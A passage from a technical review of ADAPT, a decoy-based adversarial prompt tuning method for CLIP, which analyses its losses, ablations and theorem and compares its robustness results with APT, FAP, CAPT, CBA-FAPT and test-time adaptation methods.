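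The semantic loss is the least novel component. In *Self-regulating Prompts*, Khattak, Wasim and colleagues (2023) used the same ℓ1 penalty on distance from the frozen model's text embeddings for non-adversarial prompt tuning, along with similar penalties for the image embeddings and predicted probabilities. *ANPrompt* (2025) names an even simpler forerunner, KgCoOp, which uses frozen text embeddings to limit semantic drift. It also warns that frozen features can introduce misleading text or visual clutter and so weaken robustness.

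Earlier work had also used anchoring in adversarial prompt tuning. *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning* (2024) used the frozen CLIP model to counter overfitting, and *Discrete Latent Features Ablate Adversarial Attack* (Chen et al., 2026) regularised learned prompts towards hand-crafted ones. The ADAPT experiments include neither method as a baseline. ADAPT's additions to this work are the decoys and the orthogonal loss, so the ablation of those two parts matters more than the overall score.

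### What the orthogonal loss leaves free

In the two-feature bird example, the target's weights for separating the two classes had to be perpendicular to the decoy's. The full method applies this condition to the average embedding over all classes instead. CLIP chooses between classes y and c using the difference t^y − t^c, and a vector that all classes share cancels out of that difference.

A case with two classes and three dimensions shows how little the loss guarantees. Suppose the prompts have these embeddings:

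| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target prompt | (1, 0, 0.3) | (1, 0, −0.3) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Decoy prompt | (0, 1, 0.3) | (0, 1, −0.3) | (0, 1, 0) |

The two averages are perpendicular, so the orthogonal loss is zero. All four embeddings have the same length, and under either prompt the two classes' embeddings differ only in the third coordinate. The target and decoy prompts therefore classify every image the same way. If the third coordinate is a shortcut, the target uses it exactly as much as the decoy does.

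The orthogonal loss can also be high when the two prompts separate the classes by entirely different features. For example, if the target prompt gave the two classes the vectors (1, 0.3, 0) and (1, −0.3, 0), and the decoy gave them (1, 0, 0.3) and (1, 0, −0.3), both pairs would average to (1, 0, 0) and the loss would be at its maximum.

A real prompt can't move its average so freely, because the same 16 vectors determine every class embedding. A change that shifts the average usually changes the differences between classes as well, so the orthogonal loss may affect those differences indirectly, but it doesn't measure whether the target and the decoy use the same features. Subtracting the average from each class embedding and then penalising the squared cosine class by class would come closer to the bird example. Chen and colleagues say they average the embeddings to capture the dominant direction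 that all classes share, but that direction has the least influence on which class is predicted.

### Results on new classes

With the TeCoA encoder and a perturbation budget of 4/255, the untuned prompt reaches 42.16% clean and 16.14% robust accuracy on new classes. APT lowers these to 30.13% and 10.96%. ADAPT reaches 38.98% and 15.65%, recovering about three quarters of the lost clean accuracy and nine tenths of the lost robust accuracy.

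Chen and colleagues also built a multi-modal version, ADAPT-M, to compare with FAP, an earlier method that trains vectors for both encoders. ADAPT-M feeds two extra trainable vectors into each of the image encoder's first nine blocks and maps them through a small projection to matching vectors for the text encoder. The decoys have their own image and text vectors. Tuning ADAPT-M changes the image embeddings, so the limits on what a text prompt can do no longer apply.

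The table gives clean and robust accuracy on new classes. The "recovered" column is the share of APT's drop in accuracy, relative to the hand-crafted prompt, that ADAPT recovers. The first two rows are averages over 11 datasets, and the others are averages over 10.

| Encoder and budget | ADAPT | Recovered: clean / robust | FAP | ADAPT-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 38.98% / 15.65% | 74% / 91% | 39.77% / 16.17% | 41.39% / 17.76% |
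| TeCoA, 1/255 | 51.03% / 38.03% | 61% / 64% | 56.62% / 43.34% | 61.21% / 45.89% |
| Larger TeCoA, 4/255 | 50.26% / 38.01% | 59% / 73% | 50.81% / 38.78% | 54.21% / 40.83% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 48.32% / 20.31% | 70% / 91% | 45.36% / 22.35% | 50.41% / 25.74% |

Text-only ADAPT never reaches the hand-crafted prompt's average clean or robust accuracy on new classes. It is also less robust there than FAP in every row, although FAP has no decoys. ADAPT-M is more robust on new classes than the hand-crafted prompt in all four rows. With OpenCLIP, trained on a different collection of captioned images, ADAPT scored 47.13% and 19.09%, compared with APT's 39.11% and 13.69%. Chen and colleagues give no hand-crafted baseline for OpenCLIP.

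At 4/255, ADAPT has higher clean and robust accuracy than APT on the new classes of all 11 datasets. If the two methods were equally good, there would be about a one in a thousand chance that one of them would have higher robust accuracy on all 11. On base classes, however, ADAPT is more robust on six datasets and APT on five.

The comparison with the hand-crafted prompt is less consistent. ADAPT is less robust on the new classes of six datasets (Caltech101, pets, flowers, scenes, textures and actions). It is more robust on cars, food, aircraft and EuroSAT, and, by 0.04 points, on ImageNet. EuroSAT affects the average most, because APT's robust accuracy had fallen to 5.33% and ADAPT raised it to 26.56%, above the hand-crafted prompt's 22.36%. Without EuroSAT, ADAPT would average 14.6% and the hand-crafted prompt 15.5%, and ADAPT would recover 76% of the lost robustness instead of 91%. At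 1/255, ADAPT is more robust than the hand-crafted prompt only on pets and aircraft, and it is 12 points worse on flowers.

At 4/255, ADAPT-M also has lower robust accuracy than FAP on new classes in food, aircraft and EuroSAT. The gap is large on EuroSAT, where ADAPT-M reaches 20.05% against FAP's 28.00% and also falls below the hand-crafted prompt. The published ablation covers only the text-only method, so it is unknown how much of ADAPT-M's average lead over FAP comes from its decoys.

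ADAPT makes little difference where APT already transfers well. After tuning on ImageNet's thousand classes, the two methods have almost the same average robust accuracy on the ten other datasets, 11.72% and 11.70%, and ADAPT's clean accuracy is about one point higher. On four altered versions of ImageNet, including sketches and unusually hard photographs, average robust accuracy is 7.84% with ADAPT and 7.65% with APT.

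A separate test trains on a few images of every class in a dataset, so it has no unseen classes. ADAPT's harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy is 1.6 points higher than APT's with one training image per class, but only 0.5 points higher with 16. Regularisers usually help most when data are scarce, so this pattern gives no particular support to the shortcut explanation.

### Taking the method apart

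Chen and colleagues removed one component at a time and averaged the results over all 11 datasets at 4/255. "Share" in the table is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

| Version | New classes: clean | New classes: robust | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT | 30.13% | 10.96% | 36% |
| ADAPT without the semantic loss | 34.14% | 12.54% | 37% |
| ADAPT without the orthogonal loss | 37.52% | 13.16% | 35% |
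| ADAPT without the decoy pool | 36.43% | 14.75% | 40% |
| ADAPT without the dissimilarity loss | 38.25% | 14.99% | 39% |
| Full ADAPT | 38.98% | 15.65% | 40% |

The dissimilarity loss is the decoy's term α cos(t_d, t_H). All six versions have similar robustness on base classes, between 27.37% and 27.56%.

Without the orthogonal loss, the decoys cannot influence the target, which then trains on attacked images with only the anchor to restrain it. Training this way raises clean accuracy over APT by 7.4 points, out of a total gain of 8.9, and robust accuracy by 2.2 points out of 4.7. The anchor therefore accounts for most of the recovered clean accuracy, as one would expect if drift caused the drop in clean accuracy, and for a little less than half of the recovered robustness.

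The orthogonal loss adds the remaining 2.5 points of robust accuracy and 1.5 points of clean accuracy. It also raises the share of correct answers that survive an attack to 40%, from 35% with the anchor alone, which is slightly below APT's share. This is the best evidence in the paper that the decoys affect robustness specifically. If they only limited drift a little further, the share would probably have stayed near 35%.

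The contribution credited to each part depends on the order of removal. Adding the decoys to APT without the anchor raises clean accuracy by 4.0 points and robust accuracy by 1.6 points. The two parts' separate clean gains add up to more than the full method's gain, so their effects on clean accuracy partly overlap. Their separate robust gains add up to less than the full method's, so each part improves robustness more when the other is present.

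One row of the ablation does not fit the algorithm. The decoy prompts affect the target prompt only through the orthogonal loss, because the attacks, the target's cross-entropy and the semantic loss don't involve them. Removing all the decoys should therefore give the same method as removing the orthogonal loss. Yet the version "without the decoy pool" has 1.1 points lower clean accuracy and 1.6 points higher robust accuracy than the version without the orthogonal loss. Chen and colleagues don't define "without the decoy pool", which could mean several things.

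They may have replaced the pool with a single decoy, because they comment that the result confirms the need for "a diverse set of decoy prompts" and found elsewhere that going from one decoy to two improves the average score. If so, one decoy adds 1.6 points of robustness over the anchor alone but lowers clean accuracy by 1.1 points, and the second decoy adds another 0.9 points of robustness.

They may instead have left the decoys untrained, or made the target perpendicular to some other vector. In that case, most of the robust gain would come from pushing the target away from an arbitrary vector rather than from what the decoys learn, which would seriously weaken the shortcut explanation.

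The two rows may instead describe the same method, trained twice with different random seeds. The 1.6-point difference would then be noise, and the best estimate for the anchor alone would be the mean of the two rows, 36.98% clean and 13.96% robust. The orthogonal loss would add about 2.0 points of clean and 1.7 points of robust accuracy, roughly the difference between two runs of the same method. Robust accuracy on base classes counts against this reading, since it varies by only 0.2 points across all versions. But the cross-entropy loss trains directly on base classes, so scores on new classes could easily vary more.

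Removing the dissimilarity loss lowers new-class robustness by only 0.7 points, so the loss matters less than the explanation of the method would suggest. Without it, the decoys are just prompts trained on attacked images with a high learning rate, and nothing steers them away from the ordinary meaning of the class names. Either the decoys find shortcuts without being steered, or finding them has little effect on new-class robustness.

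The chosen K, α and λ scored best in a sensitivity test on the same 11 datasets, including the new classes. Chen and colleagues mention no separate validation data. Scores changed little for α between 0.005 and 0.1 and declined only slightly for λ above 0.05, so this selection probably adds little to the lead over APT. It could matter more for differences of one or two points within the ablation. Bousmalis and colleagues faced the same difficulty and openly used a small set of labelled images from the second domain to choose the settings of every method they compared.

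### Stronger and different attacks

Chen and colleagues also tested the prompts with two attacks other than PGD. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses optimisation to find a very small change that causes an error. AutoAttack combines three attacks that use gradients with a fourth, Square, that only queries the model's outputs. The table gives average robust accuracy on the new classes of ten datasets, excluding ImageNet.

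| Prompt | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack | AutoAttack as a share of PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-crafted | 14.90% | 14.59% | 13.18% | 88% |
| APT | 9.83% | 9.45% | 8.56% | 87% |
| ADAPT | 14.41% | 13.64% | 12.59% | 87% |
| FAP | 14.98% | 13.32% | 12.19% | 81% |
| ADAPT-M | 16.45% | 14.86% | 13.79% | 84% |

(The PGD averages are about 9% too low because of the division error described earlier. If the AutoAttack averages are free of it, all the shares in the last column are about eight points lower, but their order stays the same.)

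ADAPT's lead over APT is therefore not an artefact of PGD. Under AutoAttack, ADAPT also moves slightly ahead of FAP, while ADAPT-M's lead over the hand-crafted prompt shrinks from 1.6 points to 0.6.

The table also shows that APT's remaining robustness on new classes does not depend on the attack being PGD. APT keeps 87% of its robustness under AutoAttack, almost the same as the hand-crafted prompt, which was never trained on an attack. This bears on the cause of the failure, because Chen and colleagues say that an APT prompt learns to "reverse-engineer" the perturbation patterns of the training attack. A defence of that kind should hold against PGD but fail under attacks that produce different patterns.

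This refutation is only partial, because two of AutoAttack's components are refined versions of PGD, and because Chen and colleagues expect the learned patterns to work only on base classes, for which they give no Carlini-Wagner or AutoAttack results. Li and colleagues' figures partly fill that gap. On the classes it was trained on, their APT prompt kept about four fifths of its PGD robustness under AutoAttack, so its defence was not mainly a response to PGD's own patterns there either. A prompt that leaves the image encoder unchanged may still learn shortcuts tied to particular classes, but shortcuts tied to a particular attack seem unlikely.

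The two multi-modal methods lose more of their PGD robustness under AutoAttack, 16% and 19%. They change how the image encoder processes a picture, which gives training more ways to exploit weaknesses of a three-step attack. Training against an attack with more steps would test this explanation.

The last test uses the decoys to attack the target prompt. For each wrong class, the decoy-guided attack measures how strongly that class competes with the correct one under the target prompt and how well it matches what the decoys have learned. It then runs PGD towards each of the three classes with the highest combined scores and keeps the most damaging result. ADAPT's robust accuracy falls from 27.48% to 23.62% on base classes and from 15.65% to 13.66% on new ones.

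That is a proportional loss of 14% and 13%, about the same as AutoAttack causes without using the decoys. Unlike ordinary PGD, the attack aims at specific wrong classes and uses the decoys to choose them. Aiming alone could explain the whole drop. Running the same attack, but using only the target prompt to choose the three classes, would separate the two effects. If the decoys made no further difference, that result would be equally consistent with the target having stopped using their shortcuts, as claimed, and with the decoys never having found any.

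### Missing controls

The most useful missing experiment is probably to tune β for an anchor-only prompt. Chen and colleagues report results without the orthogonal loss at β = 30, a value they chose for the complete method. They found stable performance for β between 30 and 40, but that test also included the orthogonal loss. A somewhat stronger or weaker anchor might close part of the 2.5-point robustness gap without any decoys.

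Replacing the trained decoys with random ones would show whether decoys have to learn anything. The random decoys would need to be prompts with random vectors, passed through the text encoder, rather than random directions in the embedding space. A random direction in 512 dimensions usually has a cosine of about 0.04 with the target's average, so the orthogonal loss would start close to zero and have almost no effect. Embeddings from the text encoder cluster in one part of the space, so the loss would push the target away from them. If untrained prompts raised robust accuracy as much as trained decoys, that would rule out the explanation that decoys work by absorbing shortcuts.

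Early stopping is also missing, and the methods train for different lengths of time. With 16 images per class, APT and ADAPT train for 200 epochs on most datasets, while FAP and ADAPT-M train for 10. Some of FAP's advantage over APT on new classes may come from shorter training. Khattak and colleagues found that ordinary prompt tuning loses accuracy on new classes as training continues, and that stopping sooner reduces this drop but lowers accuracy on base classes. They therefore averaged the prompts from different epochs, with weights that follow a bell curve over the course of training. APT could be tested with the same averaging with almost no extra computation.

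Chen and colleagues report their results without repeated seeds or error bars. This hardly affects the comparison between ADAPT and APT, which comes out the same way on all 11 datasets, but it makes the ablation less certain, because they give only averages there and the important differences are between 0.7 and 2.5 points.

The paper is due to be presented at ACM Multimedia in November 2026, and no independent replication appears to have been published yet. A partial replication would take little compute. On DTD, a run of ADAPT takes about 17 minutes on a single graphics card, so running all six versions in the ablation with ten seeds each would take less than a day.

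## Benchmark comparisons of other remedies

Chen and colleagues compared ADAPT only with the untuned TeCoA encoder and two other prompt-tuning methods, APT and FAP. Researchers have proposed several other ways to keep CLIP robust on classes or datasets outside the training set. Some keep the tuned model close to the original CLIP, others use richer prompts or more varied attacks, and some recent ones adapt the prompt to each test image. None of them trains decoys, so their results help show whether unseen classes need a remedy aimed at shortcuts.

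### Staying close to the pretrained model

*Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning* introduced CAPT (Consistency-guided Adversarial Prompt Tuning) in 2024. CAPT inserts 16 trainable vectors into each of the first nine layers of both encoders and leaves the weights frozen. The tuned model assigns class probabilities p(x) to the clean image and p(x+δ) to the attacked one, and a frozen CLIP without trained prompts assigns q(x) to the clean image. The loss is

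$$L=\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x),y\big)+\lambda\Big[(1-a)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x+\delta),\,p(x)\big)+a\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x+\delta),\,q(x)\big)\Big]$$

CE is the cross-entropy. The KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. Its weight is large, λ = 100. CAPT uses the correct label y only for the clean image. It trains the predictions for the attacked image to match the probabilities that the two models give the clean one. These probabilities act as soft labels, which also reduce robust overfitting in ordinary networks.

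The adaptive weight a sets how strongly CAPT follows the frozen model. The paper says it depends on the models' reliability, but the printed formula favours the less reliable one. It simplifies to

$$a=\frac{p_y}{p_y+q_y}$$

where p_y and q_y are the probabilities that the tuned and frozen models give to the correct class of the clean image. If the tuned model gives it 80% and the frozen model 20%, then a = 0.8, and the frozen model gets four fifths of the weight. Its influence therefore grows as the prompt fits the training images better. That might even help against overfitting, but the ablation includes no version with a fixed weight.

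The 2024 paper claims to be the "first to investigate the over-fitting problem of adversarial prompt tuning". Chen and colleagues do not cite it and claim to be the first to find robust generalization overfitting. Both claims can be true, because the 2024 paper discusses overfitting as a general loss of accuracy on unseen data and tests transfer from ImageNet to other datasets, while Chen and colleagues tied the decline specifically to unseen classes. Their explanation is less new, since the 2024 paper had already attributed overfitting to the distribution of the adversarial examples in a small training set.

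CAPT was tested under a change of image style after being tuned on 16 images per ImageNet class with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The table gives robust accuracy on ImageNet and three altered versions of it.

| Test images | APT | CAPT without the frozen model | CAPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 12.33% | 18.45% | 21.73% |
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 9.04% | 14.08% | 17.04% |
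| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.04% | 15.24% | 15.67% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 6.97% | 12.36% | 13.38% |

The frozen model adds about three points on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 but one point or less on the two collections that look least like the training images. One would expect a remedy for overfitting to help more on those two. Without the frozen model, CAPT keeps about two thirds of its lead over APT on ImageNet. All four tests use only classes seen in training. On the ten other datasets, which have different classes, the paper reports that CAPT was the most robust method on all but EuroSAT, and suggests that satellite images are too unlike ImageNet.

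CAPT's scores on familiar classes are surprisingly high. Its clean accuracy on ImageNet was 60.98%, compared with 40.78% for APT and 39.63% for hand-crafted prompts. In Chen and colleagues' test with the same kind of encoder and the same budget, FAP reached only 43.29%, even though the test used half as many classes. The frozen model cannot explain CAPT's high score, because CAPT scored 60.53% without it. Longer prompts and training on clean images may contribute, but CAPT should not be treated as the strongest method until someone reproduces the result. At a budget of 1/255 and with 16 images per class, CAPT was less robust than APT on ImageNet, Caltech101 and pets, and more robust on cars, food and aircraft.

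CAPT's ablation doesn't show which part would help unseen classes either, since it tests only the training classes of the cars dataset. Training on clean images alone gave 8.47% robust accuracy. Adding consistency with the model's own clean predictions raised this to 33.24%, adding consistency with the frozen model instead raised it to 29.44%, and adding both gave 35.65%. Ordinary adversarial training was slightly more robust, at 36.70%, but had 44.35% clean accuracy compared with CAPT's 76.07%. (The full method's scores match neither of CAPT's main results on cars, and the paper doesn't state the budget.)

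PMG-AFT, also from 2024, fine-tunes the whole image encoder, using the pretrained model as a guide. The CAPT paper argues that this is inefficient and may damage what the encoder learned in pretraining. Adversarial Prompt Distillation learns from a teacher on clean images. Its teacher and student, according to Wang, Wang and colleagues in *TAME* (2026), both have image and text prompts and train at the same time, so the student learns from a changing teacher rather than a fixed one.

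CAPT's consistency terms compare probabilities over the training classes only, and ADAPT's semantic loss also covers only those classes. Both can therefore benefit a new class name only through the prompt vectors that all classes share.

### Linked image and text prompts

FAP, another method from 2024, trains prompts in both encoders and links them through a projection. Unlike APT, it can change the image embeddings. It uses adversarial examples to learn the text embeddings that supervise the image embeddings. Its loss encourages consistency between clean and attacked inputs.

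Feng, Wu and colleagues built on this design in *Stabilizing Cross-Modal Bidirectional Attribution* (2026). They noticed that an attack on the image changes which parts of the image and the text contribute to the model's decision. Their method, CBA-FAPT, trains the prompts to keep these contributions stable.

CLIP's image encoder cuts the picture into patches, and its last attention layer combines the patches' vectors into one summary. For patch i, let v_ic be entry c of its vector and λ_i the cosine between the summary's query and the patch's key, the two vectors that attention compares. The gradient w_c is the rate at which the image-text matching score changes with entry c of the layer's output. The patch's contribution is then

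$$A_i=\lambda_i\sum_c w_c\,v_{ic}$$

A patch gets a large positive value if the summary attends to it and its content raises the score, and a negative value if its content lowers the score. CBA-FAPT penalises the ℓ2 distance between the image maps before and after the attack, and the KL divergence between the corresponding text maps. These penalties have weights of 0.05 and 0.03, compared with 5 for the cross-entropy on attacked images and 1 for the cross-entropy on clean images.

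Feng and colleagues ran the base-to-new test with ordinary CLIP at a budget of 1/255 and averaged the results over three random seeds. The table shows the results as the losses are added one at a time. "New/base" is robust accuracy on new classes divided by robust accuracy on base classes.

| Method | Base classes: robust | New classes: clean / robust | New/base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked images only | 30.69% | 46.18% / 20.25% | 66% |
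| Plus clean images | 35.72% | 51.74% / 23.38% | 65% |
| Plus stable image maps | 36.45% | 53.42% / 24.17% | 66% |
| Plus stable text maps (CBA-FAPT) | 38.22% | 55.74% / 25.44% | 67% |
| FAP | 38.05% | 49.58% / 21.86% | 57% |

Training on clean images as well as attacked ones accounts for 3.1 of the 5.2 points gained in robustness on new classes, and the two map penalties add the other 2.1. The share of correct answers on new classes that survive the attack stays between 44% and 46% throughout, so the method gains robustness there mainly by classifying more clean images correctly. Robustness on base classes rises by about the same proportion.

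CBA-FAPT leads FAP by 3.58 points in this test, but the lead almost disappears after training on all thousand ImageNet classes. CBA-FAPT then averages 24.69% robust accuracy across ImageNet and the ten other datasets, and FAP averages 24.23%. ADAPT's lead over APT disappeared in the same way. These remedies seem to matter most when a prompt is trained on only a few classes.

### Mixtures of prompts and more varied attacks

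One prompt may not suit every image, so AMPT uses a mixture of several prompts. Wang and colleagues tested a similar idea by adversarially training a fixed bank of prompts on ImageNet, with a small network that determines how to combine them for each image. On ViT-B/32, the version of CLIP that uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels, this bank averaged 23.8% robust accuracy over 11 datasets under PGD, compared with 23.6% for FAP. Under AutoAttack, its robust accuracy fell to 5.8%, while FAP's fell to 18.9%. AMPT may do better, since it is a different method, but mixtures of prompts need to be tested against attacks other than PGD.

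ER-APT varies the attacks instead. During training, it evolves adversarial examples from one another to get a more diverse set than gradient steps alone would. This should help new classes in particular if prompts fail on them because the prompts have learned the patterns of one attack. If the problem is that the embeddings of new class names drift, more diverse attacks on the base classes offer no obvious protection.

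### Adapting the prompt to each test image

Test-time methods need no labelled images of the target classes. TAPT (2025), R-TPT (2025) and TAPT's successor TAME (2026) adapt the prompt to each test image. A prompt adapted to a single image is not trained long enough to overfit a set of base classes, although TAME starts from a bank of prompts trained on ImageNet.

For each image, TAME makes 255 randomly cropped and flipped copies. It keeps the tenth of these 256 views on which the model is most confident and updates the prompts once to lower

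$$L=H(\bar p)+\tfrac12 L_{\text{adv}}+\tfrac12 L_{\text{clean}}+L_{\text{mix}}$$

H is the entropy of the average prediction over the remaining views, which is low when the predictions agree on one class. The two alignment terms compare the mean and variance of the image encoder's internal vectors at each layer with values precomputed on ImageNet, using an adversarially trained prompt for L_adv and an ordinary prompt for L_clean. L_mix keeps the five prompts in the bank different from one another and stops the model from relying on just one. None of the terms requires the correct label.

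Most of TAME's benefit comes from alignment. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues report 25.31% robust accuracy without adaptation, 30.46% with the entropy term alone, 57.63% with alignment alone, and 61.70% with both. The first figure seems to be for ViT-B/32 and the last for ViT-B/16, which has 28.0% robust accuracy without adaptation. So TAME also keeps the model close to a reference, but does so through the statistics of the image embeddings.

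The table gives average robust accuracy over ImageNet and ten other datasets at a budget of 1/255. "APT, both encoders" is adversarial prompt tuning with separate prompts for images and text. TAPT uses a single prompt, whereas TAME uses a bank of prompts. R-TPT lowers the entropy of each view separately, then combines the views' predictions according to their reliability. ViT-B/16 uses smaller patches than ViT-B/32.

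| Method | ViT-B/32: PGD / AutoAttack | ViT-B/16: PGD / AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| APT, both encoders | 20.8% / 11.0% | 22.7% / 17.2% |
| FAP | 23.6% / 18.9% | 22.1% / 16.2% |
| Fixed bank of prompts | 23.8% / 5.8% | 25.7% / 10.8% |
| R-TPT | 44.2% / 46.3% | 48.9% / 51.4% |
| TAPT | 46.6% / 49.0% | 48.1% / 53.8% |
| TAME | 47.9% / 49.1% | 51.6% / 54.1% |

The test-time methods have about twice the robust accuracy of the others, but they were tested against a weaker attack. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model's weights and perturbs the image "prior to inference". The defence then changes the prompt, so the attacker cannot adapt the perturbation to the model that makes the final prediction.

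AutoAttack should be a stronger attack than PGD, and it lowers the scores of the three methods that train their prompts in advance. But all three test-time methods score higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, on both encoders. This is probably because AutoAttack stops perturbing an image once the model misclassifies it, whereas PGD keeps raising the loss for all its steps. AutoAttack's images would then lie just across a class boundary, where a small change of prompt can more easily correct the prediction.

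A fairer test would let the attacker optimise through the random views and the prompt update. Until someone runs it, the scores in the last three rows show robustness only to attackers who don't anticipate the defence. Train-time methods use the same prompt for every image, so the ordinary attack already targets the final model.

TAME's adaptation also adds between 0.105 and 0.172 seconds per image on a single H200 graphics card, or up to about 2.4 hours for 50,000 images. The slower versions take about a hundred times as long per image as ADAPT needs to classify an ImageNet picture on an older card. Clean accuracy hardly changes, averaging 63.4% with ViT-B/16 compared with 63.0% for the fixed bank.

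More prompt updates help more against larger perturbations. Going from one update to four raises TAME's average robust accuracy from 51.6% to 53.1% at a budget of 1/255 and from 18.3% to 28.8% at 4/255. But the prompts have to be reset regularly. Resetting them after every 32 images instead of every image raised robust accuracy on ImageNet slightly, to 62.76%. When Wang and colleagues never reset them, it fell to 0.14%.

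### Which scores can be compared

The published results come from four different set-ups. Feng and colleagues don't mention a robust encoder, and their untuned model averages only 4.26% robust accuracy, so they must have started from ordinary CLIP.

| Scores reported in | Image encoder | Main budgets | PGD steps: training / test | Classes in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | ViT-B/32 with TeCoA | 1/255 and 4/255 | 3 / 100 | Base and new classes of each dataset |
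| The CAPT paper | ViT-B/32 with TeCoA | 1/255 and 4/255 | 3 / 100 | Training classes, and other datasets after ImageNet |
| Feng and colleagues | Ordinary ViT-B/32 | 1/255 | 2 / 100 | Base and new classes, and other datasets after ImageNet |
| Wang and colleagues | Ordinary ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and larger | 1/255 | 2 / 100 | ImageNet and other datasets |

FAP appears in three of these papers, which makes it possible to see how much the set-up matters:

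| Test of FAP | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| New classes, TeCoA, 4/255 (Chen and colleagues) | 16.17% |
| New classes, TeCoA, 1/255 (Chen and colleagues) | 43.34% |
| New classes, ordinary CLIP, 1/255 (Feng and colleagues) | 21.86% |
| ImageNet and ten others, ordinary CLIP, 1/255 (Feng and colleagues) | 24.23% |
| ImageNet and ten others, ordinary CLIP, 1/255 (Wang and colleagues) | 23.6% |

FAP's score on new classes doubles at the same budget when it uses a TeCoA encoder. The number of steps in the training attack also differs, but the encoder is probably the main reason. CBA-FAPT's 25.44% and ADAPT's 38.03% on new classes at 1/255 therefore can't be used to judge which method is better.

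The last two rows are roughly comparable, since both come from ordinary ViT-B/32 models tuned on ImageNet. In these rows, two laboratories' measurements of FAP differ by 0.6 points, which is more than CBA-FAPT's 0.46-point lead over FAP in that test.

CAPT uses APT's datasets, budgets, attacks and training lengths, so the two methods' scores on familiar classes can be compared. CAPT's scores can't be compared with ADAPT's scores on new classes. CAPT is probably the most useful baseline missing from Chen and colleagues' experiments, because it also uses a frozen model to counter overfitting and was tested with the same kind of encoder. It could be run on the base-to-new split without changing the method. The test-time methods would need a separate comparison under attacks that account for adaptation.

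### Remedies that name no shortcuts

FAP outperforms text-only ADAPT on new classes without using decoys, which counts against the idea that a method has to find shortcuts before it can avoid them. It is much weaker evidence against the existence of shortcuts, because a method can avoid them without identifying them. For example, keeping a prompt near the hand-crafted one limits how far it can move towards a shortcut, and requiring it to classify clean images as well prevents it from relying entirely on attack patterns.

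A remedy's effect on the balance between base and new classes is more informative. Removing shortcuts that work only on base classes should help new classes most. ADAPT's results fit this prediction. Robust accuracy on new classes is 40% of that on base classes with APT and 57% with ADAPT, while robust accuracy on base classes barely changes. But the anchor alone raises the ratio to 48%, so part of the improvement doesn't depend on the decoys.

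In Feng and colleagues' ablation, the ratio stays close to 66%. Training on clean images and keeping the maps stable make both base and new classes more robust, so they seem to improve adversarial training in general. The results give little evidence of a shortcut that helps base classes at the expense of new ones.

The small leads after training on ImageNet fit both explanations. Under the shortcut account, a feature that separates a thousand classes is less likely to be specific to a few of them. Under the other explanation, a thousand class names constrain the shared vectors more, so the embeddings of new names can drift less.

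Wang and colleagues' results contain evidence that robustness depends on the attack. On ViT-B/32, APT with prompts in both encoders keeps about half of its PGD robustness under AutoAttack, and the fixed bank keeps a quarter. Both also lose more than half of it on ImageNet, whose classes they were trained on, so they fail against other attacks and not specifically on other classes. Text-only APT lost far less with a TeCoA encoder, so prompts inside an ordinary image encoder may learn attack-specific defences that a text prompt cannot.

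ADAPT's decoys could help test the shortcut account on these other methods. For each pair of new classes, the test would compute the difference between the two text embeddings, once under a trained decoy and once under an APT, FAP or CAPT prompt, and measure how closely the two differences align in direction. All prompts would use the same starting encoder. If APT moved towards the decoys during training and the more robust methods did not, even though none of their losses includes decoys, that would independently support the shortcut account. If all of them moved equally close to the decoys, the recovery of robustness would need another explanation.

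## What the mathematical guarantees cover

Chen and colleagues support ADAPT with experiments and a theorem. If a tuned prompt meets a certain condition, its error on new classes cannot exceed a fixed bound, however much the shortcuts differ from those in the base classes. They use the theorem to argue that the semantic and orthogonal losses protect new classes. The proof is correct, but the condition can hold without any decoys, and the bound is never lower than the hand-crafted prompt's error.

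### The theorem

All image and text embeddings in the theorem have length one. Chen and colleagues split the embedding space into two perpendicular subspaces, a semantic part S and a shortcut part U. Every image embedding, attacked or not, is then a sum z = s + u, with s in S and u in U. They make three assumptions:

- The shortcut part u has length at most B. Its distribution may otherwise change in any way between base and new classes.
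- The hand-crafted text embeddings lie entirely in S.
- For all but a fraction ζ of new-class images, the semantic part favours the correct class y over every wrong class c by a margin of at least γ, which is greater than zero:

$$s\cdot(t_H^{y}-t_H^{c})\ \ge\ \gamma$$

Two quantities describe the tuned prompt:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{sem}}=\max_c\|t_t^{c}-t_H^{c}\|_2,\qquad \varepsilon_U=\max_c\|P_U\,t_t^{c}\|_2$$

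The semantic deviation ε_sem is the farthest that any class's embedding has moved from its hand-crafted version. P_U keeps only the part of a vector that lies in U, so the shortcut leakage ε_U is the length of the largest such part in any class's embedding. The theorem is that if

$$\gamma>2\varepsilon_{\text{sem}}+2B\,\varepsilon_U,$$

the tuned prompt misclassifies at most a fraction ζ of new-class images.

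To prove this, take a new-class image that has the required margin. The tuned prompt classifies it correctly if z·(t_t^y − t_t^c) is positive for every wrong class c. This score difference splits into two terms:

$$z\cdot(t_t^{y}-t_t^{c})=s\cdot(t_t^{y}-t_t^{c})+u\cdot(t_t^{y}-t_t^{c})$$

Each tuned embedding in the semantic term equals the hand-crafted one plus a displacement. The hand-crafted embeddings contribute at least γ to the term, and the two displacements can subtract at most 2ε_sem, because s has length at most one and each displacement has length at most ε_sem.

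Because u is perpendicular to S, the shortcut term depends only on the parts of the text embeddings that lie in U. Each of these has length at most ε_U, and u has length at most B, so the term is at least −2Bε_U. The whole score difference is therefore at least γ − 2ε_sem − 2Bε_U. The condition makes this positive, so the correct class scores higher than every wrong one. Only images without the required margin can be misclassified, and they make up at most a fraction ζ of all images.

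Suppose γ = 0.10, B = 0.5, ε_sem = 0.03 and ε_U = 0.02. The displacements reduce the margin by at most 0.06 and the shortcut reduces it by at most 0.02, so the correct class still leads by at least 0.02. If 80% of new-class images have the margin γ, the tuned prompt classifies at least 80% of them correctly.

### A limit set by the hand-crafted prompt

The checks on the theorem that follow do not appear in the paper, though they start from its assumptions.

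Because the hand-crafted embeddings lie in S, the shortcut part of an image has no effect on their scores:

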